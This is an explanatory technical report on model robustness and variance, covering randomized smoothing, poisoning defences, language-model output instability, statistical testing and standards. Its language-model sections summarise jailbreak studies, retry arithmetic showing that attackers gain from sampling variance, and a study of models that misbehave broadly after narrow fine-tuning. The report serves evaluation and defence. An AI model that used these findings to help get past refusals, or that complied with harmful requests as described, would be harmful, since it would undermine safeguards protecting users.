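Randomized smoothing can guarantee robustness because it takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that the network assigns to the winning class. Moving the original input by a Euclidean distance d can't reduce this share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

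where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. This holds for any network, because the two sets of noisy copies overlap so much. The winning class keeps its majority as long as d is less than

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is a common special case of a formula that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64, and a share of 99% guarantees 1.16. A maximum-norm attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so neither radius covers every such attack. In practice, a program estimates a lower limit for p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

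Averaging several models can enlarge the certified radius. Suppose the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival follows a normal distribution over the noisy copies, with mean 1 and variance 1. The correct class then wins about 84% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.5 when σ = 0.5. If 80% of this variance is common to ten networks and the rest is independent across them, averaging the networks reduces the variance to 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. The correct class's share of the votes rises to about 86.5%, and the radius grows by 10%, to 0.55.

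Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) found in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. The relevant variance is over noise added to one input, and averaging reduces it because separately trained networks respond differently to the same noise. But if the networks are wrong on average, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent.

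Smoothing also has costs. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured its effects on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same amount of noise as they used for voting:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
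| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

More noise increases the average radius at first, but eventually causes so many errors that the average falls, because a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero. Classes that occupy a small region of the input space have more of these errors, because many noisy copies of their images are classified as neighbouring classes. If the noise level σ is large enough, the region of such a class can disappear completely.

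### Noise without a guarantee

Some defences that add noise are supported by tests rather than certificates. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how attacks changed the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. They then added noise inside the network, varying it most in the directions of those changes, and retrained the later layers on unaltered images.

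Under a strong version of PGD with a radius of 0.16, accuracy was 33% with this noise, 4% with equally strong noise in all directions and 0% without noise. (The paper also gives 55% for almost the same radius, but that matches its result for a radius of 0.10.) Standard adversarial training did better, reaching 74% under PGD at a radius of 0.1, compared with 57% for the noise method.

These tests may overstate the benefit. The noise changes each time an attacker computes a gradient, so a step that works for one draw may fail for the next. A stronger attack would average the gradient over many draws before each step, but the main text doesn't mention this. The tests did include Square, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Square did less damage than PGD, so there is no obvious sign that the gradients were useless. But random outputs can also hinder Square, so this check is weaker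 than it would be for an ordinary network.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing on models that predict where a vehicle will go next. The attacker slightly changes the vehicle's past movements while keeping them physically possible. The defence averages predictions over 20 noisy copies of those movements.

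On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack of up to 0.25 metres raised the average error of one model, Trajectron++, from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs during both training and prediction reduced the error under attack to 0.487 metres, but more than tripled the error without an attack, to 0.376 metres. For another model, ADAPT, a version of smoothing reduced both errors, from 0.537 to 0.494 metres without an attack and from 0.655 to 0.541 metres under the same attack. Other settings made predictions much worse.

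The attacks used PGD with full access to a model, which is a serious test of an undefended predictor. Schumann and colleagues don't say whether they computed new attacks against the smoothed predictor. If they reused attacks on the original model, the results show only that those attacks transferred poorly. The researchers also didn't calculate certified limits, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

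### Voting against altered training data

Voting can also protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a method that assigns each training example to one of many parts, using a rule that depends only on that example. It trains one model on each part, with a fixed seed, and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing one example can then change only one model.

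Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an image, with 70 for "cat" and 30 for "dog". Adding or removing one training example affects at most one model, so it can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog". If 19 votes move, "cat" still wins by 51 to 49, so an attacker can add or remove any 19 examples without changing the answer. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, which may affect two models, so the guarantee covers nine replacements. The guarantee holds for any training method that always produces the same model when rerun on an unchanged part.

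This directly limits how sensitive the vote is to the training data, but not how sensitive it is to the input. All 100 models receive the same image, so a small change to it could change every vote. The guarantee also covers only a few altered training examples. Nakkiran points out that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment implies a much broader attack, in which someone imperceptibly perturbs every training image and leaves its label correct. On CIFAR-10, this would make the trained network give an incorrect class chosen by the attacker 43.7% of the time. Splitting up the training data would provide no guarantee against this attack, because every part would contain altered images.

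## What do variance and sensitivity to wording mean for language models?

Language models often change their answers, usually without being retrained. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. The answer can change because the software picks at random, the hardware rounds numbers differently, the user rewords the question, or the developer has retrained or fine-tuned the model with another seed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Only retraining and fine-tuning change the weights, so only they produce variance in the sense used so far. Researchers rarely measure this variance in the largest models because training them even once is so expensive.

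### Sampling from one model

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how sampling affects refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model acted as judge and labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, probably because it is unclear whether they are harmful. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, since two judge models agreed on only 89% of the answers that both labelled.

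Safety scores under attack also vary from test to test. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an attack on six models five times, with 100 prompts each time. The share of safe answers had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points, which includes randomness in the attack itself.

### Why repeated attempts matter

If a model gives a harmful reply with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n attempts is

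1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A tester who tries the same prompt once has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and one who tries it ten times still has a 90% chance. A tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

A model's average failure rate doesn't show how vulnerable it is to an attacker who can retry. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying each time it gets a harmful request, while another always complies with one harmful request in 100 and never with the rest. Both fail 1% of the time when each request is tried once. But after 100 attempts per request, an attacker gets a harmful reply to about 63% of the requests from the first model and only 1% from the second. For the same average failure rate, more variance between samples for the same request helps the attacker.

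Voting can reduce this risk. Suppose a system generates three replies and refuses unless at least two comply. If each reply complies with probability 1%, the system complies 0.03% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 2.9%. But if each reply complies with probability 60%, voting raises the system's compliance rate to 65%. Voting, like averaging an ensemble of separately trained models, helps only when the typical answer is right.

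### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the bias–variance decomposition to ask whether AI models fail in consistent or inconsistent ways. They define error incoherence as

variance / (bias + variance)

where bias is the squared term, as before. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors cancel out on average.

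They averaged over repeated answers from one fixed model. On multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They did not retrain the models, so the variance they measured isn't comparable with Yu and colleagues' variance over training sets.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. In most tests, each model answered every question at least 30 times. For programming, the error depended on which unit tests the model's code passed. For open-ended safety questions, which have no single correct answer, they measured only how much the answers varied.

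On all these tasks, models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally consistent or less consistent errors on the hardest questions. Averaging the output probabilities of several o4-mini answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged.

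Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. For example, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, accepted this example but defended the measure as a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The research team also acknowledged in the discussion of RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and later revised their blog post.

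*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) questions the result on reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and found that errors were less consistent in the longer ones. But a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the result could reflect the questions rather than how the models reason.

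The measure is also a poor guide to how dangerous an error is. If a harmful reply counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the bias and variance are again p² and p(1 − p), where p is now the failure rate, so error incoherence is 1 − p. A harmful reply that appears 1% of the time has an error incoherence of 99%, but an attacker with 100 attempts will probably get one.

### Numerical differences between runs

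Greedy decoding removes the random choice of tokens, but the answer can still change. As in training, the order of additions can vary between runs, and the rounding errors vary with it. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Everything the model writes after that point can differ.

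In one study, four models ran with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. For two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning, it was below 2 points on both tests.

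A longer answer has more points where rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, two runs differ about 2% of the time for a 200-token answer and about 39% of the time for a 5,000-token answer. Doing the calculations in 32-bit precision removed nearly all the variation in accuracy.

Users of a commercial service usually can't control these conditions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how such services process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the order of additions does too. Engineers can keep the order fixed with software that always adds numbers in the same sequence. Repeated runs then give identical outputs, though those outputs can still be wrong.

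### Harmless rewording

Rewording a question tests a model's sensitivity to input without an attacker searching for the worst wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by 6 to 10 percentage points. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-4 failed a mathematics problem after a change in sentence structure, replying that it didn't have enough information, although the correct answer to both versions was 188 mm.

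Rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which models failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly. Memorizing test questions should help models most on the original wording, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. As with retraining, a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. If rewording turns 14 answers in 100 from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 8 points although 20 answers have changed.

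Not every behaviour is this sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in which of two problems models dealt with first, across 262 paraphrased prompts and four models. The researchers had discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges considered faulty, so the result applies only to careful rewordings.

### When rewording shifts the average output

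Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, split the effect of harmless changes into bias and variance. Let M(x) be one of the model's internal outputs for a prompt x, such as its score for a particular answer, and let δ be a random change to the prompt. The change in the output is

f(x, δ) = M(x + δ) − M(x)

The average shift in the model's output over δ is the perturbation-induced bias. It is measured from the model's original output, not from the true answer as bias was in the earlier sections. The variance is also over changes to the prompt, with the weights fixed.

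The average output can shift even if the changes to the input average zero. Suppose M(x) = 1 − x² and the original input is x = 0. Changes of 0.5 and −0.5 both lower the output from 1 to 0.75, so the perturbation-induced bias is −0.25 and the variance is zero.

Let C be the largest absolute bias over m prompts, and V the largest variance. Zhou and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − φ, the output moves by less than

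C + √(Vm/φ)

for all m prompts. Reducing V shrinks only the second term. If the output can't change too steeply, they prove another bound that replaces the variance with a limit on the slope, but it still contains C. Making the model less steep therefore isn't enough either.

Suppose a positive score means the right answer and the original prompt scores 1. If rewording lowers the score by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every reworded prompt gets the wrong answer. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 only makes the error more consistent. If the average shift were zero and the standard deviation 0.5, only about 2% of reworded prompts would get the wrong answer, assuming the shifts are normally distributed.

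The proposed remedy is to estimate the shift and subtract it. The simplest version subtracts the same constant from every output, which moves the decision threshold. If prompts from two classes score −1 and 1, and rewording raises both scores by 1.5, subtracting 1.5 restores the original scores. But if rewording moves both scores towards zero, no constant can restore both. A more flexible version estimates the shift separately for each prompt, as a linear function of the layer's input. Fitting it requires original and reworded prompts but not the correct answers.

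Zhou and colleagues tested this on nine classification tasks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 prompts per task and 200 altered versions of each prompt. Format changes altered the template around the question, and text changes included typing errors and stray markup. They selected only tasks on which such changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the losses below are not typical of all tasks. The table shows averages for the flexible correction, with changes in accuracy as percentages of the original value.

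| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost before correction | Share of the loss recovered | Effect of the correction on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26% | 20% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 17% | 68% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 18% | 93% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21% | 66% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 27% | 51% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 3% | 55% | −1.1% |

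The correction usually recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered prompts. Its benefit also varies widely between tasks, especially for Llama with format changes. In one task, format changes lowered Llama's accuracy by 20.9 percentage points. Subtracting a constant recovered 11.1 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by 10.1, while the flexible correction recovered 16.9 points and lowered it by 1.9.

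Most of the tests involve single-token answers. In a smaller experiment on longer answers to mathematics problems, correcting an early layer of Qwen recovered 63% of the lost accuracy, but correcting a late layer reduced accuracy further.

The correction also let Zhou and colleagues certify more prompts. A prompt is certified if the model should answer at least 90% of its randomly altered versions correctly. For Qwen, when the alterations were format changes, the share of certified prompts rose from 9% to 56%. Certification does not guarantee adversarial robustness, because an attacker can search the remaining 10% for a version that the model answers incorrectly.

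### Fine-tuning and retraining with another seed

Fine-tuning the same model with different seeds can change its accuracy considerably. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tasks and found variances of up to 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning seeds was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random token sampling can't explain this variation.

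Safety behaviour also varies with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending on the seed. Part of this range may come from sampling, because they also tested at a temperature of 0.7. But fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, whatever the seed.

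Safety training shows a similar pattern. *DACE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with three seeds per method, and the main safety gains were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on Qwen3-8B. Their rates of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, but their rates of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. A single run can therefore reveal a large effect, but a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

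*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task, and found that this effect depended strongly on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes much more computation to repeat. Madaan and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, and each took about 15,000 hours of graphics-processor time. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation in loss across five pretraining runs of a smaller, 111-million-parameter model, except at the highest learning rate. Models with almost the same average loss can still respond differently to particular prompts.

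### Do retrained models fail under the same attacks?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured training variance and attack success on the same models. Jailbreaks are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to overcome a model's refusal. The researchers took 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset. They ran the same safety training on each model separately with two different seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

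For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the rates of non-refusal matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise:

| What differs between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and dataset | 0.779 |

Pretraining a model again on the same data therefore changes which prompts succeed almost as much as pretraining it on different data. Changing the seed matters less than retraining itself. When Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, data and data order, the correlation was still only 0.844. Tiny numerical differences during training had almost as large an effect as a new seed, much like the one-bit change that Summers and Dinneen made to an image classifier.

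Most of the vulnerability still carries over between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model succeeded 93% as often against the other. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs when pretraining was repeated, compared with 67% when only safety training was repeated.

The pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, more than the pretraining run (32%) or the safety-training seed (19%). Even so, someone who compared two datasets by training one model on each would rank them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

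The absolute failure rates are uncertain because the automatic judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 28%. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,200 answers from four models, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did.

These results show that attack success varies between training runs, at least in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but not that procedures with more variable runs produce models that are easier to attack. Testing that would require comparing many training procedures on both the variation between their runs and their average vulnerability.

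## What must be shown before a model is relied on in deployment?

If an organization deploys one frozen model, it needs tests of that model. If it regularly retrains the model behind a service, it also needs evidence about its training procedure, because users will rely on models that don't exist yet.

Low variance across retraining runs supports the claim that next month's model will behave much like this month's. It can't replace attack tests, because similar models can all fail under the same attack. Evidence of low variance matters most when updates are released untested, because users then have no other protection. If every new model must pass a full set of tests before release, the evidence is mainly useful for predicting how often releases will be delayed.

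### How many trials are enough?

As with repeated attempts on a language model, a system with a failure rate of p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 300 trials it is 0.99%. The table shows how many trials a tester needs for other bounds.

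| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The trials must be independent and resemble what the model will meet in use. Testing 300 noisy versions of one photograph gives a bound for that photograph only. Testing 30 versions of each of ten photographs is not much better, because a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others.

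A test that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% is well within a 1% limit but would fail the 300-trial test about 59% of the time. Running 2,000 trials and allowing up to 12 failures supports the same 1% bound, and this model would pass about 99% of the time.

Random trials are weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, the decision boundary near it is flat, and a perturbation half the maximum allowed length can cross the boundary if it points in the right direction. A perturbation of the full length in a random direction would cross it less than once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts, but an attacker who follows the gradient would find a way across almost immediately.

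### How many retrainings are enough?

The same formula applies when each trial is a complete retraining. If five retrained models all pass a test, up to 45% of retrainings could still fail it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 retrainings that all pass. The tester has to fix the number in advance. Someone who plans 59 retrainings, and runs another 34 if exactly one of them fails, gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence drops from 95% to about 92.5%.

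Retraining a small image classifier 59 times is feasible. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 30 seconds per pass over the data. At that rate, training 59 networks for 100 passes each would take about 49 hours. For Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter language models, 59 pretraining runs would take about 885,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

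Fewer runs are enough if the tester uses the measured scores instead of counting passes, and assumes that the scores are normally distributed. With five runs, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of retrainings will score above a floor 4.2 standard deviations below the average. With ten runs, the floor is 2.9 standard deviations below the average. The five runs in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* averaged 22.31% under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the floor would be 21.7%. For the ten MNIST networks with a standard deviation of 28.8 points in certified robustness, the floor would be 84 points below the average, which guarantees practically nothing. Five or ten runs are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed.

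Testers should report the worst run as well as the average. After ten training runs, another run under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the worst of them. Even if only 5% of retrainings produce an unacceptable model, a service that retrains monthly has a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year.

The results also depend on what the tester varied. Repeating training with 59 seeds on one dataset shows the effect of the seed, but not the effect of next month's data. Resampling the dataset for each run covers ordinary sampling variation. Retraining on the data available in each of several past months also gives some idea of how the data change over time.

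### What changes after an update?

An update can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy, just as two of Summers and Dinneen's networks typically disagreed on about a tenth of the test images. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 test images from 94.0% to 94.4% by correcting 340 wrong answers and making 300 right answers wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.25 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. But the 300 new errors matter to anyone who had come to rely on the old model's answers for those images.

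To find out why the answers changed, the developer can train a control model on the old data with a new seed. If the control changes about 6% of answers and the update changes 6.4%, most of the update's changes probably come from retraining itself rather than from the new data. Averaging several models would reduce such changes.

Continuing to train the old model, instead of starting again, would probably reduce them too, since Kwok and colleagues found that late changes to training have less effect than early ones. But the updated model may also keep more of the old one's weaknesses. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, language models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in later safety training were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks.

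A model's answers can change even without retraining. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) recommends checking a network again when it moves to hardware or software with different arithmetic.

### Attack tests and certificates

An attack test has to target the whole system that will be deployed, including any detector, added noise or ensemble. Some earlier defences withstood standard attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them. Each retrained model also needs its own attack. Reusing perturbations made for the previous model tests only whether they transfer, which makes the new model look more robust than it is.

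The result is only meaningful together with a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a vocabulary for this description. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker who can see the model's weights poses a different threat from one who can only send images and read the answers. For perturbations, the tester should also report the norm, the radius, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

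Even if an attack fails, a better one might succeed, unless a certificate proves that none can for that input within a given radius under a given norm. In their standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, ISO/IEC (2023) give the example of proving that a network still recognizes a car when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. They note that this guarantee covers only that image, not others in the dataset.

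If a program certifies a model's robustness on 850 of 1,000 randomly sampled images, one can be 95% confident that it would certify robustness on at least 83% of images from the same source. This result does not extend to larger perturbations or a different kind of image. The certificates also stop being valid when the weights change, and the program may certify far fewer images for a new model with the same accuracy.

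### Tests with random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model still gives the correct answer after a random perturbation, which represents camera noise better than it represents an attack. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models across ten architectures and seven datasets. The methods include ordinary training, several kinds of adversarial training, and methods that train on random noise. For each model, Zhang and colleagues measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, robustness to random noise, the gap between results on training and test images, and training time.

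The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before the noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.03 | Correct answers kept, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
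| On the most harmful random noise (CVaR) | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Adversarial, aimed at random noise (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The ordinary network kept 97.6% of its correct answers under small random noise but lost all of them under attack. With training on random noise, it kept a larger share under noise but still none under attack. Adversarial training improved both results, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally provides robustness to random noise as well. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise.

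The phrase "for free" doesn't account for the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that a network misclassified before noise was added, because they don't count a stable wrong answer as robust. That is reasonable for a measure of robustness, but a user also cares about those images. Multiplying the robustness score by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classified correctly both before and after the noise. With noise of up to 0.03, this share is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the one trained on PGD attacks. With noise of up to 0.12, the shares are 44.6% and 79.5%, respectively. The better choice of network therefore depends on how much noise the deployed system will encounter.

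Robustness also depends on the type of noise. At a noise level of 0.12, the ordinary network kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise but 31% under Gaussian noise. An average can also obscure images that the network misclassifies unusually often. At a noise level of 0.03, about 10% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly had a failure rate above 1%, compared with 2% for the network trained on PGD attacks.

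The benchmark also shows why testers need images that the model hasn't seen. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 25 points higher on training images than on test images. The ordinary network showed no gap only because it failed on both. The main results give one figure per method and don't show how much it varies across random seeds, so small differences between similar methods may be due to chance.

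### Shifted data, monitoring and fallback

Deployed models often meet data that differ from their training data. The draft ISO/IEC standard gives the example of a speech recognizer built for the German spoken in Germany. Adding background noise tests the recognizer within its intended domain, while testing it on Austrian German goes outside that domain. If a system works better for men than for women, even a change in the share of male speakers from half to 80% will raise its average performance.

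Each important condition needs its own test, because models that score the same on ordinary data can differ widely under other conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues found with networks tested on pixelated images. These tests are often small, which makes their results imprecise. If a model correctly classifies 90% of 200 images from a new camera, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 4 points either way. Good results under several known conditions also don't guarantee good results under one that nobody thought to test.

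Monitoring can catch some of what these tests miss. ISO/IEC would require developers to regularly collect representative data from use and test the network against the same thresholds as before its release. They should do this more often for riskier applications. The main weaknesses of monitoring are that it finds failures only after they have happened and that someone usually has to supply the correct answers.

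A fallback limits the damage in the meantime. The simplest is to restore the previous model, which works well if the new one came from a bad training run. It works much less well against an attack, because many perturbations that fool one model also fool retrained versions of it. To handle attacks, the organization needs a fallback that doesn't share the models' weaknesses, such as human review.

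### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of how dependable they are, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency is measured by running the same task several times:

- **Outcome consistency** is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed.
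- **Trajectory consistency** has two measures, which compare the mix of actions that the agent takes in different runs and the order in which it takes them.
- **Resource consistency** falls as costs, running times and similar quantities vary more between runs.

Outcome consistency is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds. With five runs per task, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. Because the score depends only on the variance between runs, an agent that always fails also scores 1. Five runs are too few to judge a single task.

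The three robustness measures divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. One covers tool faults such as timeouts, another covers different data formats or tool interfaces, and the third covers paraphrased instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. But a score of 1 doesn't show that individual results are stable, because gains and losses can cancel out.

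Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

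Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most models handled tool faults and format changes well, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely.

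The tests also show that errors in a benchmark can distort such results. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident. An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks. Without them, the agents were more accurate and their stated confidence matched their results better.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, with stricter requirements if no human approves its actions. Their scores cover ordinary variation in fixed models. The researchers did not test adversarial attacks or retrain any model, so an agent with high scores would still need attack tests and, after each update, new measurements.

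### What laws and standards ask for

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. They can achieve robustness through methods such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.

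Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity instead of robustness. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them, but sets no perturbation radius or minimum accuracy under attack. It doesn't mention repeated training runs either. Its requirement of consistent performance throughout the lifecycle arguably covers performance after retraining, but the article doesn't specify how a provider should demonstrate this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

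The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, so it can't require any evidence, including evidence from retraining the model. It also doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

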